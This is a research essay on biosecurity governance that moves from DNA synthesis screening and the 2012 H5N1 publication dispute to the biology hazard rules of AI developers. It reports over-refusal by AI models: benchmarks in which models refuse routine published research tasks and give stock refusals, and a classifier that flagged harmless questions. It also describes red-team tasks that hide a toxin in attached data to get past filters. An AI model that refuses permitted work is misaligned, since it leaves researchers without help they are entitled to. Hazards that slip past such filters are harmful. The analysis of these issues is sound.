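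Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the policy applies only through grants, so it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. Two bills would close this gap. Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill in January 2026, with Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Representatives introduced the House bill on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists it as still in committee. In mid-November, NTI was urging Congress to merge the two and pass the combined bill early in its next term.

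The European proposal is the most ambitious. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and companies that did not comply could face penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the proposal to be adopted in 2027. They describe Britain's guidance as thorough but lacking any enforcement comparable to the American funding condition.

China is the largest market without national guidance, although BGI and another big supplier, Tsingke, belong to the IGSC. This is a large gap, because China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends adding screening to US-China talks about AI. Mehta and Hopkins have more confidence in the market. A Chinese supplier that wants to sell to American researchers with federal grants will have to meet American standards, so they expect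 compliance to spread without a treaty. That may well happen, but it would be little evidence that anyone in China considers the standards legitimate.

### Suppliers who want a law

The industry asked for binding rules, though its motives changed over time. The companies that organised in 2006 lobbied for well-defined regulation partly to prevent laws they considered clumsy. When Maryland's legislature considered certifying DNA suppliers in 2021, however, the state's technology trade association opposed the bill, arguing that the matter needed federal regulation, and its sponsors withdrew it.

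By 2026 the requests had become more urgent. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed federal bills, and Gammack asked Congress for national standards with "real consequences" for companies that ignore them. Suppliers that screen lose orders to those that do not, so they have a commercial interest in a rule that applies to everyone. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and so might use regulation to protect their position. These interests do not make the requests insincere, and they are the sort of economic motive that Maurer's approach would lead one to look for.

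The comparison with AI developers came closest to a test on 3 June 2026, when scientists, technologists and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory for all makers of synthetic DNA. They argued that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most people's hands. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reported the letter, and The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* named Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis as signatories.

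In signing the letter, the heads of three AI companies agreed that voluntary screening was not enough for DNA suppliers, even though that industry has a common protocol, official lists of dangerous organisms and members on several continents. The letter did not concern AI models. But a developer whose chief executive signed it can hardly cite the suppliers' voluntary system as sufficient authority for its own hazard rule, which has no common protocol or official list behind it.

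## The view that one country's experts cannot decide what the world may know

In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave key details out of papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that had killed people in Indonesia and Vietnam. Health officials in those countries had no other source for the details, unlike a customer turned away by one DNA supplier, who can try another.

People can object to this kind of withholding even if they accept that the board meant well and knew its subject. They argue that a country in danger has a claim to whatever others know about the danger, so anyone who withholds that knowledge needs the country's consent. On this view, hazard rules have the same defect. When Anthropic's staff decide that Fable will not help with virology, they also decide this for a public health laboratory in Jakarta, without asking Indonesia.

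The H5N1 dispute is the main evidence for this view. The board's advice lasted little more than three months after it became public, in good part because of foreign objections.

### Two studies and a warning

H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died. In 2006 NIH convened a panel to set priorities for bird-flu research, and the panel wanted to know how the virus might evolve to spread from person to person. NIH then funded two teams to study this. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who held posts at universities in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. The virologist Robert Webster, who sat on the panel, recalled that its members paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface", according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*,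 a *Nature* article reprinted by Scientific American.

Both teams produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Nobody had known before whether H5N1 could acquire that ability in any mammal. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and his wording caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials. In November he told a reporter that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2012) recounts in *Science versus Spin*.

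The general result was a warning to every country with infected poultry. The details might help those countries' laboratories recognise dangerous changes in the viruses they collected, but also help someone make a dangerous virus deliberately.

### The board's advice and the journals' condition

On 12 October eight members of the NSABB received the two manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review. The whole board soon joined the review, and its 22 voting members and their advisers exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and data that would let others repeat the work. The government announced the advice on 20 December. The board had reviewed a few papers before, including two in 2005 on reviving the 1918 pandemic virus, but had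 never asked for such a restriction.

The board's members published their reasons in *Science* on 31 January 2012. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (National Academies, 2013) reprints the article. The members had agreed unanimously that the possible harm was of "unusually high magnitude" and exceeded the benefits of full publication. They argued that governments could still act on the warning if the journals printed only the basic result. They called this "another Asilomar-type moment" and wanted a rapid international discussion, because they thought that no small segment of government, science or society should choose the direction of the life sciences alone. The board therefore accepted part of the argument against it, although it gave its advice before any such discussion took place.

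The advice was not binding, so *Science*, which had accepted Fouchier's paper, and *Nature*, which had accepted Kawaoka's, could legally have printed everything. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the editors agreed in principle to the cuts on the condition that the US government create a way for researchers and health officials who needed the full papers to get them. The government said that it was working on one. Without it, the cuts would keep the details from flu laboratories as well as from terrorists.

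### The researchers' pause

On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. Scudellari, in *Experts Debate H5N1 Research*, counts 39 signatories from around the world. They promised to stop experiments that made highly dangerous bird-flu viruses spread more easily among mammals, as well as work with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other US agencies said they would observe the pause in research they conducted or funded.

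The signatories wanted to give governments and international bodies time to discuss what should happen next. They left open the question that most of the dispute was about, which was whether the journals should print the two papers.

### Twenty-two people in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) had already objected, though not to the cuts themselves. In a statement on 30 December, its officials wrote that they were deeply concerned about possible misuse of such research, and that the research must not undermine the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's member states had adopted in May 2011.

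The framework was a response to an earlier quarrel over who benefits from flu viruses. Countries with outbreaks send samples to WHO's network of laboratories, where scientists track how the viruses change and prepare strains for vaccines. Around the start of 2007 Indonesia stopped sending its H5N1 samples. Its health minister complained that foreign companies used them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. After years of negotiation, the member states agreed that sharing viruses and sharing benefits were equally important. Laboratories that receive potential pandemic viruses through the network must work with scientists in the countries of origin and give them credit. Fouchier and Kawaoka had obtained their samples through the network before the framework existed, so they had broken no rule. But WHO had just persuaded governments to send their viruses abroad in return for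 a share in the results, some of which an American board now wanted to withhold.

On 16 and 17 February, WHO held a 22-person meeting in Geneva that was closed to the press and the public. The participants included Fouchier and Kawaoka, officials from the US institute that had funded the work, editors of both journals, the NSABB's acting chair Paul Keim, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They traced how the virus samples had travelled from their countries of origin to the two laboratories. They also read the full papers and the redacted versions under tight security.

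The participants agreed unanimously that nobody could set up a system for sharing the missing details soon enough. Most concluded that the journals should print both papers in full, after a delay in which WHO would explain the research to the public and experts would review its safety. Keim and Anthony Fauci, who directed the funding institute, did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). The group also extended the researchers' pause without setting an end date. David Fidler, an international law expert at Indiana University, told Butler that most participants seemed to have rejected the US position and accepted the delay hoping the US government would reconsider.

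By the end of the month, *Divides emerge in US, world response to mutant flu* (Sheridan, 2012) was describing a split between the United States and the rest of the world. That was too simple, since the Dutch government also had doubts about publication. But US officials were isolated in Geneva, and NIH asked its board to look at the papers again.

### The votes of March 2012

The board met on 29 and 30 March on NIH's campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers to clarify the benefits and explain the safety precautions, and both came to answer questions. The 18 voting members unanimously recommended that *Nature* publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

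The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The majority now thought that the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because the viruses described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They had also heard unpublished evidence about H5N1 in nature, which suggested that laboratories could use the papers' details in surveillance. Finally, they feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information with potential health benefits, and that this would damage the cooperation that pandemic preparedness depends on.

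The six dissenters concluded that the same paper by Fouchier would directly enable misuse. They doubted that surveillance laboratories could make much use of the details soon, since those laboratories were poorly equipped to detect a dangerous virus before it spread. The virus might also evolve differently in nature than it had in the laboratory, and searching for these particular changes could then distract from more important ones.

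The votes are weaker evidence than they seem that the members changed their minds. Officials had told them that redaction was no longer possible, so they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access to some of the data.

One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, protested in a letter of 12 April that was leaked to the press. He wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. He complained that most of the invited experts did this kind of research and had an interest in the result, and that the organisers had not invited the disinterested scientists he suggested. Nobody who did front-line surveillance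 was present, although surveillance was a main argument for publication. The NIH official responsible for the board disagreed.

On 20 April NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June. WHO issued safety guidance for such experiments in July. The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, but only for countries that had settled the conditions for the work. The United States had not yet done so, and scientists with American funding had to wait even if their laboratories were in other countries.

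### Why restricted sharing failed

The board's original compromise needed a system that would give the details to the right people and nobody else. According to their report, the participants in Geneva considered how such a system might work and could not answer several basic questions:

- Which laboratories would qualify, and by what criteria?
- Which organisation would govern access?
- How could anyone deliver the details securely, and would the recipients keep them confidential?

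The last of these was probably the hardest. As an illustration that is not WHO's, suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of letting the details out. The chance that none of them does is 0.99ⁿ for *n* recipients, which is about 82% for 20 recipients and less than 1% for 500. Flu surveillance takes place in a great many laboratories and countries, so any useful list of recipients would have been too long to keep the details secret. Many flu researchers had already seen the papers. The participants also thought that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because neither team had used novel methods.

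Collins told the board in March that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system quickly. Export controls commonly exempt publicly available information, so a government that privately sends the missing pages to a laboratory abroad may need a licence that it would not need for a published article. Under freedom-of-information laws, a health ministry that received the details might have to give them to anyone who asked.

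Officials in Indonesia, one of the countries that had supplied the viruses, saw redaction as withholding information. H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers there. Indonesia had stopped sending samples once before, and if it did so again, American scientists would no longer be able to track the virus in one of the places where it was most likely to become a human disease. The NSABB's majority worried about losing affected countries' cooperation, but never said that those countries had a right to the details.

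This weakens the dispute as evidence for the view. It shows that a country with something to bargain with can make unilateral withholding harmful to those who do it, but not that the country's consent is morally necessary. The difference matters for AI because a ministry that objects to Anthropic's biology rule has much less to withhold in return. Scientists in many countries wrote the papers and deposited the genetic sequences from which AI models learn biology, so they could make a similar claim to a share of the benefits. But they have already published most of that material, and no agreement like WHO's framework entitles them to anything for it.

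### The Dutch export licence

Many Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier from publishing at all, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They had no suitable law, so they turned to the European Union's controls on the export of goods and knowledge that could help make weapons. Because *Science* is an American journal, they treated sending it the manuscript as an export that needed a licence. No European government had required an export licence for a scientific paper before.

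The European rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier claimed the exemption. At other times he had described his work as a way of preventing bird flu or finding vaccines, which sounds more like applied research. In April 2012 he said he was prepared to publish without permission, as Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* Doing so could have led to up to six years in prison. Later that month he applied for a licence under protest, and the government granted it.

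His employer, Erasmus, went to court to overturn the requirement. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government, citing among other things the UN Security Council's resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would need a permit too. In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment on procedural grounds, reasoning that Erasmus had no reason to sue because it had received its licence.

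The courts therefore left the main question open. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who worked on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity, said in an interview with Arms Control Law that most people still assumed a licence was necessary. He also pointed out that a scientist who published in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, even though readers abroad could have the article within minutes.

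The code of conduct had not prevented any of this. Fouchier had sat on its advisory board and used the code when he planned the study. In van der Bruggen's account, such a code makes scientists think about misuse but does not settle whether a particular experiment is acceptable. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences later recommended a small permanent advisory board for such cases (van der Bruggen 2015, *Gain-of-Function Debate*). In October 2014, the government declined to create one because it thought its own offices had enough expertise.

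Unlike the NSABB, the Dutch officials had legal power over Fouchier, and his employer could challenge them in court. But they also decided what Indonesians could read, and had no more consent from Indonesia than the Americans did, so their better mandate at home does not answer this objection.

### The case for the board

The demand for consent also applies to publication. If somebody had used Fouchier's paper to start a pandemic, people in Indonesia would have been among the dead, and nobody had asked them to accept that risk either. Every choice open to the journals would have affected countries that had not agreed to it.

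The NSABB's members had a sensible reason to prefer caution while they consulted others, because the journals could release the details later but could not take them back. As Osterholm liked to say, "you can't unring a bell". Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was uncomfortable with redaction at first but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the experiments. The irreversibility of publication is a better argument for delay than for permanent secrecy, but the board had itself asked for rapid international talks.

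The need for the details was also less certain than the participants in Geneva suggested. They said that the findings could improve surveillance and might help with vaccines. Many of them were flu researchers, and two were waiting for their own papers to appear. Sandman told CIDRAP News that the heavy involvement of scientists, together with WHO's interest in protecting its fragile virus-sharing agreement, would seem to weight the group against restrictions. He said that how safe is safe enough is "a values question for society". He also feared that WHO would try to educate the public out of its worries. WHO's later account of its work, reposted by Cambodian News Update (2012), partly supports him, since one aim was to give member states, especially those with H5N1, information for responding to public anxiety.

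Sandman criticized both sides. In his experience, he could almost always guess experts' opinions on the technical questions, such as how well ferrets predict human infection, from their positions on publication. Fouchier's public account of his virus became much less alarming once publication was in doubt. For months he had not corrected press reports that infected ferrets had died, but at a meeting in Washington on 29 February, he said that his ferrets "get a little bit of flu but they do not drop dead".

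The second NSABB decision has a similar weakness. NIH had paid for the research, managed the board, and funded many of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted for publication, admitted the thought of offending his funder had crossed his mind, though he said he followed his conscience.

Neither the American board (the NSABB) nor the Geneva meeting could speak for the countries at risk. Those countries had representatives in Geneva, which the NSABB had not offered them in 2011, but 22 invited people are a poor substitute for the consent of WHO's member states. The critics of the 2011 advice were right that the people who would go without the details deserved a say, but they did not show that those people would have chosen full publication.

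### How managed access worked in 2025

In 2012 the Geneva participants and the NSABB both expected that scientists would someday need a system for sharing dangerous findings selectively, and the board urged the US government to build one quickly. Thirteen years later, a group of authors and a journal set one up without a government.

In October 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI and protein design, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that AI tools could produce altered versions of a known toxin that DNA suppliers' screening software mostly failed to flag. Greg McKelvey, who then handled biosecurity at the US National Security Council, saw the paper at the workshop and advised against distributing it, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The researchers worked with the developers of four screening programs to fix the problem first. AIChE's *AI-Designed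 Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the programs missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences before they were patched, and that each patched version missed only a few per cent.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* in October 2025. Anyone can read the main findings, but the authors and the journal held back some of the data and software. Researchers who want this material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. IBBIS decides who has a legitimate need, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a system of tiers, in which more sensitive material is harder to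 get.

This arrangement is close to what the NSABB wanted in 2011. It was possible this time because an organisation was ready to run it before the paper came out, so the editors did not have to rely on a government's promise. The researchers also wanted the restriction, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had opposed theirs, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference.

Far fewer people also needed the details, so the list of recipients could stay short. A flu laboratory would have had to know which changes to look for, but a DNA supplier in Seoul could install the patched software without reading the sensitive data. Other countries therefore received most of the protection without learning most of the details.

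No country had a special claim to the findings either, because the team had done its work on computers, without virus samples from a ministry that expected something in return.

AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party, which is partly fair. NTI, an American group, created IBBIS, and one of the paper's authors, Tessa Alexanian, worked there. IBBIS is still more independent of the authors and their employer than the authors themselves would have been. No government outside the United States formally consented to this arrangement or to the 2011 redaction. The comparison suggests that consent matters most when the people denied the knowledge have a serious use for it. If they can benefit without knowing the details, a competent and reasonably independent gatekeeper may be enough.

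### What a country might need from an AI model

By that standard, some parts of an AI developer's biology rule are easier to defend abroad than others. Few countries could complain that a model will not help design a toxin. But suppose an unknown virus appears in Indonesia and a laboratory in Jakarta wants help understanding how it spreads. That is a virology question, which Fable still routes to a weaker model, and the laboratory could hardly benefit without the answer. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) discusses a very similar case, in which tools that predict how readily an emerging virus spreads could guide vaccine development but could also help somebody design a worse variant. NTI recommends tiers of access based on the level of risk.

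The laboratory would be better off in some respects than a flu laboratory was in 2012. Anthropic has a vetted access programme, the kind of mechanism that nobody could build in time for the H5N1 papers. The weaker model would also give the laboratory some answer, and its own scientists could investigate the virus by other means. However, Anthropic runs the programme in partnership with the US government, so an Indonesian applicant would depend on an American company's judgement in the middle of an outbreak, and perhaps also on rules about nationality.

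AI developers could learn from 2025 by letting an outside body decide such cases, under criteria that health ministries had helped write before an emergency. The developers would still control the model, and the outside body would need enough staff to answer within days. This would not require consent from every affected country, but it would give those countries the say they lacked when the NSABB first voted.

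### US policy after the dispute

The US government responded mainly by looking for dangerous work earlier. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, officials issued a policy for regular review of federally funded research with certain pathogens and toxins. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and flu in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on flu viruses and the MERS and SARS coronaviruses. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties, and officials worried about experiments that might make these viruses more dangerous. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a special review system replaced it. A broader policy followed in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter one.

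The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and for research in countries of concern. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Borderline projects may still get funding after an independent body reviews them, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that officials plan a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but did not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.

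Infectious disease experts objected that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The health department's preparedness office, ASPR (2026), says the policy is not intended to impede publication. American officials have thus largely moved from asking journals to withhold findings to refusing to fund the most dangerous work.

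The United States can decide what research it funds without other governments' consent, and a country that wants such research can pay for it. But under the policy, some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". The administration also asked other countries to adopt similar restrictions, according to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), though they can refuse.

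## Do the rule-makers restrain themselves or other people?

In January 2012 flu researchers paused some of their own experiments, while an American board was trying to keep details of two finished studies from almost everyone else. Both measures were meant to reduce the same danger, but the WHO meeting that February extended the pause and mostly opposed the redaction. The redaction had practical problems, but it also differed from the pause in restricting other people. The board's members had read both papers in full and gave up nothing themselves.

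People who hold the four views of hazard rules disagree first about whether an AI company is restraining itself or other people. Those who cite Asilomar think Anthropic is restraining itself, while those who object on behalf of Jakarta think it is restraining others. Those who prefer the comparison with DNA suppliers agree that the company restrains its customers, and think it is entitled to. Critics of Asilomar reply that the biologists of 1975 were already restraining other people.

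The critics are partly right that the limits of 1975 restrained people other than the scientists who proposed them. A professor who put off an experiment usually had other projects, but a doctoral student whose thesis depended on it might have had none, and nobody had asked her to sign the letter. Rival laboratories had not signed it either. NIH's guidelines then bound everyone who received its funding, whether or not they agreed with the Asilomar statement.

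AI companies also lose something when they block requests. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions in July 2026 after Anthropic's Fable flagged questions about cancer research and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Anthropic was turning away paying customers in the months before a planned stock-market listing.

But a company that turns away a customer loses money, whereas Berg gave up the chance to learn something. Anthropic's own biologists still work in the company's laboratory. In June Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said that Anthropic would do preclinical drug research in areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme*. If Berg's laboratory had kept putting tumour-virus DNA into plasmids while asking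 everyone else to stop, few people would now call the moratorium self-restraint.

Whether a rule's makers have to follow it themselves matters more than whether it disadvantages them. OpenAI had to follow its own pause in training in the summer of 2026. With Fable's biology block, nobody outside Anthropic can tell what limits apply to the company's own biologists.

### A virologist in Jakarta

Suppose a virologist in Jakarta works under all four regimes. In January 1975 she wants to put DNA from an animal virus into a plasmid. In early 2012 she monitors H5N1 in poultry and wants to know which changes let it spread between ferrets. Today she orders a gene from a virus on the control lists and asks Fable how a newly discovered virus might spread.

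| | Cloning, 1975 | H5N1 papers, 2012 | DNA order, today | Question to Fable, today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does she lose? | A few weeks, then the cost of a safer laboratory | The methods and data, for some months | Time for checks, and perhaps the order | The stronger model's answer |
| Who decided? | Eleven American scientists, then the participants at Asilomar | The NSABB, whose advice two journals provisionally accepted | A company's reviewer, using governments' lists | Anthropic's staff, who wrote the classifier's rules |
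| Does she learn why? | Yes, from *Science* | Yes, from *Science* | Partly, from the public protocol and the supplier's questions | Only in general terms |
| Can she object? | She can ignore the request or ask her government for different rules | Through her government | She can send more documents or try another supplier | She can send feedback, apply for vetted access or try another model |
| When does it end? | The pause in February 1975, the precautions when national rules replace them | When the journals publish, in May and June | When the supplier is satisfied, but never for smallpox | No date, unless Anthropic admits her to vetted access |

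The decision to follow the Asilomar conference's precautions was a biologist's own only in 1975, because nobody at the conference in California could have stopped her from ignoring them. Complying might still have been harder for her than for a biologist at Stanford, because the precautions for animal-virus DNA included a laboratory with lower air pressure than its surroundings. A university that could not afford one would have had to give up the project.

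A virologist would have understood the reasons for limits on her work best in 1975 and 2012, when scientists published arguments that she could check against what she knew and dispute in print. A DNA supplier explains less, but she can learn from its questions what would change its answer. NTI notes that when an order resembles a pathogen, suppliers often ask for proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer.

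Fable's message in July told users that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work. A virologist who reads this learns that the block may be a mistake, but she can't tell whether it is one in her case. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, found something similar in earlier Claude models. They put 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models in May 2026, and 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. They take this as a sign that the models were giving a few stock refusals rather than reasoning about each case.

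A virologist whose request is refused by one company's AI model can try another's, and this is the strongest point in the companies' favour. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models identical prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. A model's provider predicted refusals and the provider's home jurisdiction did not, though the comparison included only one European model. How much of her work is refused therefore depends largely on which company she uses. That makes any one company's rule easier to tolerate, at least if the models that refuse less are also good enough at virology, which the study did not set out to test.

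The missing end date matters because people will accept many restrictions on a stranger's judgement if they know when the restrictions will end. The biologists of 1974 tied their pause to a meeting, and the flu researchers first promised to pause for 60 days. Anthropic has said it is committed to closing the gap for professional biologists, but it has given no date, so the virologist can't plan around it.

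### Whose work the filters stop

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safeguards stop the right people. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks for AI agents, models that work through a problem in many steps with files and software. They adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published research and invented 46 "Red-Team" tasks that look ordinary but have a hazard hidden in the attached data. One Routine task asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as somebody developing an antivenom might. One Red-Team task asks how to produce an unnamed protein, and the agent can discover that the protein is toxic only by examining the attached sequence.

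The tests covered ten models: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Grok 4.20 and 4.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. Some models ran in two software environments, which made 16 configurations, and each configuration attempted every task three times.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks. Configurations that refused more Routine tasks also refused more Red-Team tasks (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the wording of the request triggered both kinds of refusal. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had reasoned about the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%.

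If this pattern holds in practice, the burden falls mostly on people who describe their work plainly. A virologist who writes "immune evasion" because she studies it gets a refusal, while someone who hides a toxin in a data file often gets help. Asking honest researchers abroad to accept a burden for everyone's safety is much harder when dishonest ones can avoid it.

However, the comparison partly reflects how the tasks were written. The specialists kept words that trip filters out of the Red-Team tasks, while the Routine tasks were full of them. The result shows that filters respond to vocabulary, not that they would miss an open request for a weapon. Wintermute and colleagues claim only that a model that refuses a Routine task is being stricter than the journals that published the original research. They don't claim that a model should never refuse one.

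LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* was written mainly by people at two biotech firms, American Wetware and LatchBio, who have an interest in fewer refusals. It quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who called his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering "one of frustration". For security reasons, its authors have released only two of the 107 tasks, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the rest are fair.

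The Opus models refused most often on both kinds of task. Fable was not among the models tested, but its fallback at launch was Opus 4.8, so a biologist whose request Fable passed on could have been blocked a second time and received no answer. This is worse for agents than for somebody chatting, because a refusal at one step can end the whole job.

Safety might justify these losses if stricter models were also better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, the share of risky prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better at catching the dual-use prompts, so its additional refusals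 affected people asking about something less dangerous. Weidener and colleagues also work for a company, and their dual-use prompts include some that a drug developer might reasonably ask. Still, their results give some support to a user in Jakarta who suspects that she is losing more than safety requires.

### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that a supplier may decline to help, and that the virologist can still do everything she could do before Fable existed. This is a good defence of a block that applies to everyone, but a weaker one once the company makes exceptions. A developer that helps a vetted laboratory in Boston and turns away an unvetted one in Jakarta influences which of them publishes first, so its power to make exceptions looks more like licensing than like declining to help.

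A second reply is that the companies listen to complaints. Anthropic had expected its broad block to frustrate legitimate biologists, and about five weeks after the complaints of early July it released the revised classifier. This still blocked virology, possibly because so few users ask about it. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) estimated from Anthropic's usage data that questions about pathogens make up only 0.85% of queries. He meant to reassure readers that checking those users would inconvenience few people, but the figure also means that virologists are too few for their cancelled subscriptions to worry anyone, so they need another way to influence the rules.

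The third and most important reply is that vetted access restores what the block took away. Wybitul argues that if a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, nobody is worse off, since users can either accept the refusal as before or prove who they are. This holds only if the refusals stay the same, but a developer with a vetting scheme may feel freer to block widely because it can tell anyone who complains to apply for access.

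Vetting can restore much of the cybersecurity help that Anthropic's safeguards otherwise block. The company tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Without vetting, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the easiest tier to enter, they interrupted 46 and the model completed four. That number is low by design because the tier covers investigation and analysis rather than simulated attacks. Under Red Team Access, the safeguards interrupted none and the model completed 34. But individual researchers cannot get Red Team Access, even if they have good reasons for wanting it.

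### Getting in, and appealing

How fair vetting is depends on what applicants must prove. NTI wrote its framework for specialised biological tools, but it is a reasonable yardstick for general models too. It sorts tools into four levels of risk and asks less of people who use a tool on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse, than of people who download it:

- At the two lowest levels, anyone may use the tool on the developer's servers.
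- At the third, users confirm an email address or telephone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group.
- At the fourth, they also prove their identity more firmly, for instance by video call or official document, and show some link to the scientific community, such as publications.

NTI's example of the third level is a model that designs adeno-associated viruses able to evade immunity, which is close to what the researcher in Lyon wanted. By that standard, an institutional email address might be enough for her. NTI would probably put Fable higher, because it considers tools that work across many organisms riskier. Even then, the virologist in Jakarta could qualify with an identity document and a few publications, and NTI would accept a reasonable explanation from somebody without publications. NTI asks for project plans only from people who want to download the highest-risk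 tools.

NTI also warns that measures of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Its interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a human reviewer rather than automated checks alone. Some doubted that foreign scientists would readily use a platform run by the US government. Anthropic's partnership with that government could likewise deter eligible biologists from applying.

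OpenAI publishes its criteria, and they are demanding. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers its general models rather than GPT-Rosalind, is open only to organisations. Applicants must have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. On the form, they also attest to having channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk, and a named person who monitors insider threats. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A drug company already has all these arrangements, while a university department in Jakarta might have to create them from scratch. Public-health work is an approved use, but an individual epidemiologist cannot apply.

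OpenAI can also suspend access "in its sole discretion", without a refund, and can change the terms by posting new ones. The terms provide no way to appeal, whereas Ron Fouchier's employer could at least take the Dutch government to court over his export licence.

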